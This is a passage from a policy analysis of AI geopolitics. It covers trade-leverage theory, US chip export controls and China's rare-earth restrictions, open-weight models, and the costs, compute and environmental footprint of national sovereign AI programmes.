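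### How trade becomes influence

The basic theory comes from Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which distinguishes two ways trade makes a state more powerful. The supply effect is that the state obtains goods that strengthen it directly, such as fuel for its army. The influence effect is that it can hurt its partners by stopping the trade. As the economist Barry Eichengreen explains, a dominant state could arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself.

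Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which by the late 1930s bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, though these were a tiny part of Germany's imports. Germany could have bought tobacco elsewhere, but Bulgarian growers had no other customer of that size. Germany's influence therefore depended on how much Bulgaria gained from the trade, and on how long and painful the adjustment would be if it stopped.

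In *Beyond asymmetry* (published online in 2009), Hirschman criticised his own earlier argument for treating such an imbalance as stable. A small country that depends on one large partner has a strong reason to work on escaping that partner's influence, while the partner pays less attention because the trade matters little to it.

According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They measured influence from trade in general, so their findings do not show how much leverage Washington gets from AI.

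### Hubs and chokepoints

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) covers the networks that carry money, goods and information around the world. Large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. SWIFT, the Belgium-based system banks use to send each other payment instructions, is one. A state with authority over a hub can cut adversaries off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard observe every inmate.

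A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that authority. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that the United States and its allies could together monitor financial messages and cut countries off from them. On the internet, the United States could spy without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut other states out. The June 2026 order was an attempt to use export-control law for that purpose in AI, and no court has decided whether the law allows it.

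Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud systems that serve them. Suppliers there can both observe their customers and cut off their access. Anthropic discovered the 2025 hacking campaign because the attackers were using its service. But the two powers conflict, since a customer that loses access may move to a model that the old supplier cannot observe.

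Scholars disagree about how long a hub's power lasts. Farrell and Newman think networks create lasting imbalances of power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom they criticise, expected the imbalances to shrink as other countries caught up. Farrell and Newman's view is convincing for SWIFT, because every bank wants to join the network that other banks already use. It is less convincing for AI models. A tax office does not get better answers when other tax offices use the same model, so it has less reason to stay with it. Nvidia's chips are in between, because programmers have written so much software for them.

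### How leverage wears off

These theories suggest a simple rule. A state's leverage is the target's loss until it finds a substitute, minus the state's own loss. Suppose a cutoff costs the target €10 billion in the first year and costs the sender, the state that imposes it, €2 billion a year in lost sales. The target gradually finds substitutes:

| Year | Share replaced | Target's loss | Sender's loss | Difference |
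|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | €10 billion | €2 billion | €8 billion |
| 2 | 30% | €7 billion | €2 billion | €5 billion |
| 3 | 60% | €4 billion | €2 billion | €2 billion |
| 4 | 80% | €2 billion | €2 billion | €0 |
| 5 | 90% | €1 billion | €2 billion | −€1 billion |

Over the five years, the target loses €24 billion and the sender loses €10 billion. If the target had spent three years preparing before the cutoff, it would start at the fourth row and lose only €3 billion in two years, while the sender would lose €4 billion. If nervous customers in other countries also left, adding €2 billion a year to the sender's losses, the sender's leverage would be gone by the third year.

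The power gained by cutting off supply does not necessarily decline if the technology keeps improving. A domestic chip that could do 80% of the work of last year's best foreign chip might do only half the work of this year's. A government may also cut off supply to keep a rival weak rather than to win a concession. It might then accept losses larger than those it inflicts, and would judge the policy by how long the rival went without the technology.

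### American chip controls on China

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It wanted to slow China's progress in AI, and justified this mainly by citing military uses. As Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review, officials later changed the performance limits, added many Chinese companies to their blacklist and drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. In April 2025 they banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but they reversed the ban within months.

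The most ambitious version was the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have governed where advanced chips went worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its three tiers: eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else, including Poland, a NATO member, faced caps on imported computing power. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Allies in the middle tier objected, and the Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. No one was denied a chip under the rule, but those allies had seen that Washington was prepared to ration chips.

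American policy then moved towards allowing sales. After meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful chip, though not Nvidia's best. From January 2026 officials considered applications one by one. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

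Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but that Beijing then withheld permission for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason.

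An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. Beijing was giving up this compute while its companies were short of it. Reuters explains this as an effort to reduce dependence on American technology, which is what Hirschman's later argument predicts. A government worried about another American reversal might reasonably prefer a guaranteed market for its own chipmakers. Beijing might also have been holding out for better chips.

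Washington was tightening its rules again at the same time. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best Nvidia processors had still been able to rent time on them in overseas data centres (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On 16 November the United States moved to stop this (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026)).

After four years, the controls have limited how much compute China has. It has received only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022, and Huawei is nowhere near replacing Nvidia. But the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, partly because they are smuggled, allegedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and partly because developers can make their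 models more efficient. DeepSeek, for example, saved computing power by using memory more efficiently and got training data from other models.

More efficient methods shorten the delay, but chips still matter. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer with one-eighth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in two years. By then the leader would have a better model, because it can use the same methods on more chips. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so their developers must have made up much of the difference in other ways, such as distillation, rented chips or better engineering.

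The controls may also have encouraged China to build its own industry. Phenomenal World (2025) judges them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, though China already had the ambition to lead in AI before the controls. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* mentions a Chinese model from June 2026 that its developer reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips. If that is true, American controls can no longer prevent that kind of training, although running a model for hundreds of millions of people takes far more chips.

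Washington faces a dilemma over whether to sell AI chips to China. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales there in its last reported quarter, and Washington can threaten a cutoff only while such sales continue. Hirschman's influence effect is therefore an argument for selling. The supply effect is an argument against, because chips keep working for years after delivery and strengthen the buyer whatever the seller later decides. By contrast, the owner of a model that customers use over the internet can withdraw access after selling it.

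*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks for lessons in CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. It examines whether today's controls are as powerful as their advocates claim, and whether the debate overlooks some of their drawbacks. One of those drawbacks became obvious in 2025, when China used a chokepoint of its own.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

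Rare earths are a group of metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors. China refines most of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week in May.

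The two governments reached a deal in June. China would approve more exports, and the United States would drop several restrictions it had just imposed, including one on chip-design software. In July Washington also allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again, and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described this as part of the bargain over magnets.

In October China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi agreed to a truce. The United States lowered a tariff, and each country suspended a measure for a year: China its new controls, and the United States a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

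This was coercion in Krasner's sense, and it changed American policy within about three months. The rule explains this result, because China earns very little from rare earths and so lost little by withholding them, while a factory that lacks a cheap magnet may be unable to finish a $40,000 car. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones, so it has far more time than the car factory.

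China's control of rare earths will probably give it leverage for years, but Beijing has given other countries a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the American government bought a stake in the rare earth mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on China will be slow. After China interrupted its supply in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer and built up stocks, yet more than a decade later it still bought over half of its rare earths from China.

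### Satellite navigation and encryption

Europe built Galileo because it worried that the United States might cut off its access to GPS, which never happened. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the same worry led Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, and they put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars. The American monopoly still lasted a long time. Galileo began offering services only in December 2016, sixteen years after Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Russia and China would probably have wanted their own military navigation systems whatever the United States did with GPS, so Europe is better evidence of how countries respond to the risk of being cut off.

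Encryption was harder to control because anyone could copy it. In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad to stop adversaries from communicating in secret. Woodward and Rogoyski say the controls failed. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the software, and companies lobbied against the rules, which the government had largely dismantled by 2000.

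For several years, though, the rules did affect what foreigners could buy. American companies sold weakened versions abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a thousand computers each testing a million values a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. Foreign customers who understood this had good reason to look for a different supplier.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a similar arrangement for AI, with different countries receiving different versions of the same American system. This would be easier to enforce than the encryption rules because the models stay on American servers. The gap between versions would also be harder for customers to measure. They could check the length of an encryption key, but a ministry might not know how much better the unrestricted model was at finding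 flaws in the ministry's software.

### Whether open-weight models remove the lever

A state that has a model's weights and enough chips can keep running it through a cutoff, so open-weight models change the pattern in the table above. The state loses little at first, because its open model is only a few months behind the frontier, but it loses more each month if no newer open model appears. A state whose model was four months behind when open releases stopped would be sixteen months behind a year later.

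Washington could make that more likely. After reports in July 2026 that it might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a trade group wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking for safeguards based on what a model can do and how people use it. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to officials that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Both sides had commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with the free ones, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind.

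If Washington told cloud companies to stop hosting Chinese models, the users affected outside the United States would mainly be those who rent American clouds. The trade group wanted the government to treat a service operated from China differently from published weights that someone else runs at home. That distinction is sensible if the government is worried about Chinese access to data, but it does not address the fear that a published model might help attackers.

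Beijing could cut off the supply of Chinese models. Compliance Week points out that in 2023 China published rules for releasing AI models, and that it would need to add little to them to control who receives finished models and whether weights leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest Beijing might cut off supply if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. But China has a strong reason to keep publishing, because open models win customers who distrust Washington. It would lose many of those customers if it copied the American restrictions.

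Open weights thus protect a state well against a short cutoff but poorly against a long one. They also make chips more important, because a government that replaces a foreign model service with an open-weight model needs chips to run it.

### Denying models compared with denying chips

The June 2026 order took effect within hours, faster than any earlier restriction, and was easy to enforce because the models never left Anthropic's servers. But it lasted only eighteen days, and its main effect may be, as with GPS, to persuade others to build their own. Macron warned that European governments could not rely on models that might disappear overnight. James Lewis of CEPA expects the order to spur foreign competition, as misapplied export controls have done before, and doubts that it denied China much. The choice of targets was also odd. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist, noted on ChinaTalk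 that Canadians had lost access to the models while advanced chips could still go to China.

The evidence so far suggests that denying models hurts sooner, while denying chips hurts for longer. Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on some cyber tests about five months after the order, whereas Huawei is still far from matching Nvidia after four years. But this compares one brief suspension with a long-running policy with gaps, so more evidence is needed to make the comparison reliable.

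The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres offers a test of chip denial. If Chinese developers relied heavily on rented American chips and officials enforce the rule, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year or two. If the models keep up but their developers raise prices or ration access, the shortage is limiting China's use of AI more than its ability to design it. The result will be harder to interpret because Beijing has refused the H200, so some of the shortage is now its own choice.

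Researchers could test model denial by recording how long rivals take to match each model that American companies or officials withhold. The five months for Mythos 5 is a single observation. If the next few models took a year or more to match, withholding models would look much more effective than it does now. Analysts could then compare the cost of each month of delay from chip bans and from withheld models. Suppose a chip ban cost American companies $9.6 billion in sales and delayed a rival by three months, while withholding a model cost $2 billion and delayed the rival by one month. Each month of delay would cost $3.2 billion with the chip ban and $2 billion with the withheld model.

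Such a calculation would still not account for customers who leave. Governments publish many of their large contracts, so researchers could track for two or three years whether governments that lost Fable 5 moved sensitive work to domestic or open-weight models. They could compare this with how buyers of American chips behaved after the Diffusion rule. A future order that cut off some countries but not similar ones would give a clearer answer than the June order, which cut off everyone.

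## What national AI programmes have bought

Governments were paying for their own AI long before the June 2026 order, so there is some evidence of what they got. A programme reduces dependence if it would allow more of a country's services to continue after a foreign supplier cut the country off. Most of the available data are about spending, which is a poor guide to whether services could continue.

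### Who pays, and who supplies

The fullest record of national AI programmes is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers government-backed AI projects since December 2022 in every country except the United States and China. To be included, a project needs a documented government commitment, a real contribution of money or resources, and a stated national interest in domestic AI. Buying ordinary access to a foreign chatbot doesn't count. If the budget is public, the government must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

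The index's first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's creators. In August, CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) raised the count to 184 projects in 67 countries. Forty percent of those countries had only one project. Spending is even more concentrated. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that ten countries account for roughly 90% of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

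The share of projects that disclosed a foreign partner fell from about 70% in April to 63% by August. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects, involved an American company. Nvidia supplied chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

The fall might mean that governments are finding more suppliers at home or that they are disclosing less. For example, the index lists only Spanish and EU partners for a planned health-AI centre in Spain and gives the chips as "not specified", although the centre will almost certainly need foreign chips.

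The spending figures are less reliable, because they combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud" has a listed budget of $3.54 billion and just over 4,000 Nvidia chips. Even at $80,000 a chip, including buildings and cooling, the chips would cost about $320 million, so most of the budget must be for something else or not yet spent. The index also does not record what would happen to a project if its partner left.

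### What the frontier costs

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, and the compute used rises fivefold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million in hardware and energy to train. If the cost had risen 3.5-fold every year since, training a frontier model would cost about $3.2 billion by September 2026. At the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's range of growth rates, where the cost doubles each year, it would be about $450 million. Both figures are extrapolations, and they leave out salaries and failed experiments.

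The data centre costs much more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026, less than 16 months after builders began clearing land. Its computers could draw 946 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That paper also warns that one in five of its power estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Large sites typically cost about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

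A country that paid this once would soon have to pay again. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers had nearly doubled every year, and projected that the largest in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have more than three times Colossus 2's mid-2026 computing power by January 2028.

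### What it costs to run a model at home

Running a finished model is far cheaper than training one. Colossus 2 cost about $81,000 per chip, including buildings and cooling. At that price, 1,024 chips would cost about $83 million, which is within Woodward and Rogoyski's range for domestic inference. Those chips could run 16 copies of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which needs at least 64 chips per copy. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip and would have to replace the chips every few years.

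Many governments could also train a smaller model from scratch. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $5 million to $8 million, not counting staff, data and earlier experiments. The developers published the weights, so no one can cut off Korea's access to the model.

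### What would still run after a refusal

If the United States refused to supply a country, that country would get no new American chips or Nvidia software updates, whichever programme it had chosen. Its installed chips would keep working, but security flaws in their software would go unfixed, and newer models might run badly on them or not at all.

The programmes differ more in their installed chips, models and staff. These are rough judgements, based on who owns and operates each system:

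| Programme | Chips already installed | Models | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE campus | Would run if the Emirati owner could operate them alone | OpenAI's would stop; downloaded open-weight models would continue | Emirati staff would stay; American partners could withdraw theirs |
| Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN | Would run | Its own Arabic models would continue | Depends on how many foreign engineers it needs |
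| EU gigafactories | None yet; existing public supercomputers would run | European and open-weight models would continue | European operators would stay |
| India | Would run at Indian providers | National models would continue | Mostly domestic |
| Japan | Would run in Japanese-owned data centres; American clouds could close | Japanese-language models would continue if hosted at home | Domestic teams would stay; American cloud staff could leave |

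### The Gulf states

The UAE is building the most ambitious site. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* describes a campus in Abu Dhabi that will eventually host 5 gigawatts of data centres. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Washington had restricted exports of advanced technology to the UAE because of the country's close ties to China, and the Emiratis accepted limits on those ties as part of their AI partnership with the United States. Chatham House says one drawback of this kind of alignment is losing a rival bloc's technologies, markets and partnerships.

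Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, records no working compute at the site yet. It forecasts 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028, at a total cost of $37.9 billion. The forecast is uncertain because the latest satellite image is a year old. G42 and Oracle can reportedly buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year together. The full site would need about 800,000 chips if they were as fast as those in Colossus 2, so it depends on a larger allowance or much faster chips.

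OpenAI will be the site's user, so the UAE will host a great deal of compute without controlling the main models that run on it. G42 probably owns the chips, and could switch them to open-weight models if it were refused access to OpenAI's. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is more exposed, because Oracle operates it and would have to obey an order from the US government. Despite the limits on its ties with China, the UAE has a national model project based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to CNAS.

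Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has bought less so far. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that HUMAIN has bought 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation used in Colossus 2. Those chips would give it about 4% of Colossus 2's computing power, which is plenty for running Arabic models in government offices but not enough to compete at the frontier.

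### Europe's gigafactories and one American site

The EU's gigafactories are still at the bidding stage. EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived and that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December. This is only weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days.

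Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU now wants four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000, or at least 600,000 in all. An older estimate of 400,000 to 500,000 assumed four or five sites of about 100,000 each; the Council of the EU (2025) had described a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced chips. In the United States, Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips in June 2026 by Epoch AI's count, of which 110,000 were GB200s and the rest newer GB300s. The older figure of 550,000 was Elon Musk's plan for the site, according to Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans*.

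The chips also differ in speed. Those in Colossus 2 do the work of about 2.5 H100s each, whereas EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary briefing slides, gives the European targets in H100 equivalents. In the same units, the European sites look much smaller:

| | H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 | 20% |
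| Seven gigafactories, full size | 600,000 | 54% |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.11 million | 100% |
| Meta's Hyperion, expected January 2028 | 3.7 million | 333% |

By November, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which brings the full European programme down to 40% of its size. This comparison assumes that the final tender, like the slides, counts in H100 equivalents. If it required 600,000 of the newest chips instead, Europe would get about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. That is unlikely on the programme's €30 billion budget, because at Colossus 2's prices 600,000 new chips would cost about $49 billion, while 600,000 H100 equivalents would cost about $19 billion.

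Most of the public money is also uncertain. The EU has secured €1 billion in all, with €100 million for each smaller site and €200 million for each larger one, and member states are to match it. The EU hopes to add four times as much for the second phase, but that money would come from its next long-term budget, which member states have yet to agree on. Each site needs €4 billion to €5 billion or more, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), and private investors would supply most of it.

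The EU's conditions would give it real control over the finished sites. The lead company must be European-owned, the data must stay under EU law, and the operations must be immune to foreign legal orders. But bidders may sign up large foreign cloud companies as main customers, and those companies could run their share of the compute themselves. The EU also encourages European chips but does not require them, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure American chips, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. If the US refused to supply more chips after the first phase, Europe would therefore have roughly a third of the planned compute and no obvious way to buy the rest.

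Private companies are building faster in Europe. Epoch AI expects a data centre in Sines, Portugal, which Nscale owns and Microsoft uses, to have 470,000 H100 equivalents by September 2027. That is more than twice the capacity of the first phase of all seven gigafactories, and it should be ready about a year earlier. But a European government could not count on using it in an emergency. Governments could rely more on the EU's existing public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places Germany's JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in France in 2027.

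### India, Japan and Britain

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. At the Delhi summit in February 2026 it presented two national models, Sarvam and Param2, and in the first half of the year it added four infrastructure programmes. Syed and colleagues counted 34,381 chips at 14 cloud providers, and the total has since passed 38,000. Even if every chip matched an H100, together they would have only about 3% of Colossus 2's computing power. Spreading the chips across many providers makes it harder to train one very large model, but it also limits the damage if one provider fails.

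Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but they need not depend on the United States or China. This seems right for running models but is harder to accept for chips, since India's national programme has no domestic ones.

Japan takes a selective approach, combining American chips and clouds with Japanese-language models for government services. This has been expensive, and Japan is one of the two largest spenders in the index. Chatham House warns that hedging between suppliers requires the expertise to combine their systems and can make all of their governments suspicious. Hedging also protects a service only if the government has a copy of the model and spare chips in its own country.

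Britain, India, South Korea and Taiwan are among the few countries with working programmes for compute, models and data. Britain's programmes did not protect its plans when OpenAI decided to shelve Stargate UK.

### Water, power and forgone spending

A data centre's environmental impact depends mostly on its size and how it is cooled. Syed and colleagues estimate that 1,024 H100 chips in the UAE would use 34.3 million litres of water a year with evaporative cooling. Immersion cooling, in which the machines sit in a liquid that carries away heat, would cut this to about 570,000 litres. Both figures are rough estimates based on national averages.

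With evaporative cooling, a gigawatt site running at full power would need about 26 billion litres of water a year. That is roughly what 140,000 people use in the UAE, where consumption exceeds 500 litres per person per day. Much of the country's drinking water comes from energy-intensive desalination. Epoch AI does not know how Stargate UAE will cool its machines. In India, 271 data centres of all kinds used roughly 150 billion litres in 2024, drawn from the same river basins that irrigate farms.

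A 1,024-chip cluster needs only 1.6 to 2.4 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. The carbon emissions depend on how a country generates it:

| Where the 1,024 chips run | Tonnes of CO₂ a year |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 14,330 |
| India | 13,795 |
| UAE | 9,624 |
| Kenya | 1,964 |
| Sweden | 412 |

Bangladesh could cut its computing emissions by 97% by renting the same computing in Sweden, but it would then depend on a foreign host. Its national AI policy calls for buying chips centrally but doesn't specify where to put them. The location matters because more than a fifth of the country's land floods in an average year and the power supply is unreliable. Syed and colleagues recommend small models for countries in this position.

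Data centres also create few jobs for the money. An American development agency invested $300 million in data centres in Africa that created about 100 direct jobs, or $3 million per job. The EU and its members hope to spend €10 billion on gigafactories. With the same money, each of the 27 member states could spend €50 million a year for more than seven years on testing AI systems and training staff. That would not increase Europe's supply of compute, but it would help every ministry that has to choose or replace a model.

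### Whether the money reduced dependence

CNAS argues that building a national data centre to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". This is true, but the shift is useful. If American supply were cut off, a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would feel the effects over years instead of in a day. CNAS also wants Washington to become the world's "sovereign partner of choice", so its advice to work with American technology serves an American interest.

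Switzerland's national model, Apertus, is one of the best examples of a modest but useful model. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Apertus is one of 21 national models in the CNAS index that governments had trained from scratch by June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. All are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

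No country in the index has reached the frontier through its spending. The UAE may come closest in compute, but it is building its largest site for an American company's models. None of these programmes has had to cope with actually being refused chips, because the June 2026 order covered only two models. The case for building at home is therefore strongest for small systems that run essential services. A 1,024-chip cluster would cost about 0.2% as much as Colossus 2, and a government could test such a cluster by disconnecting a tax office from its foreign supplier for a week.
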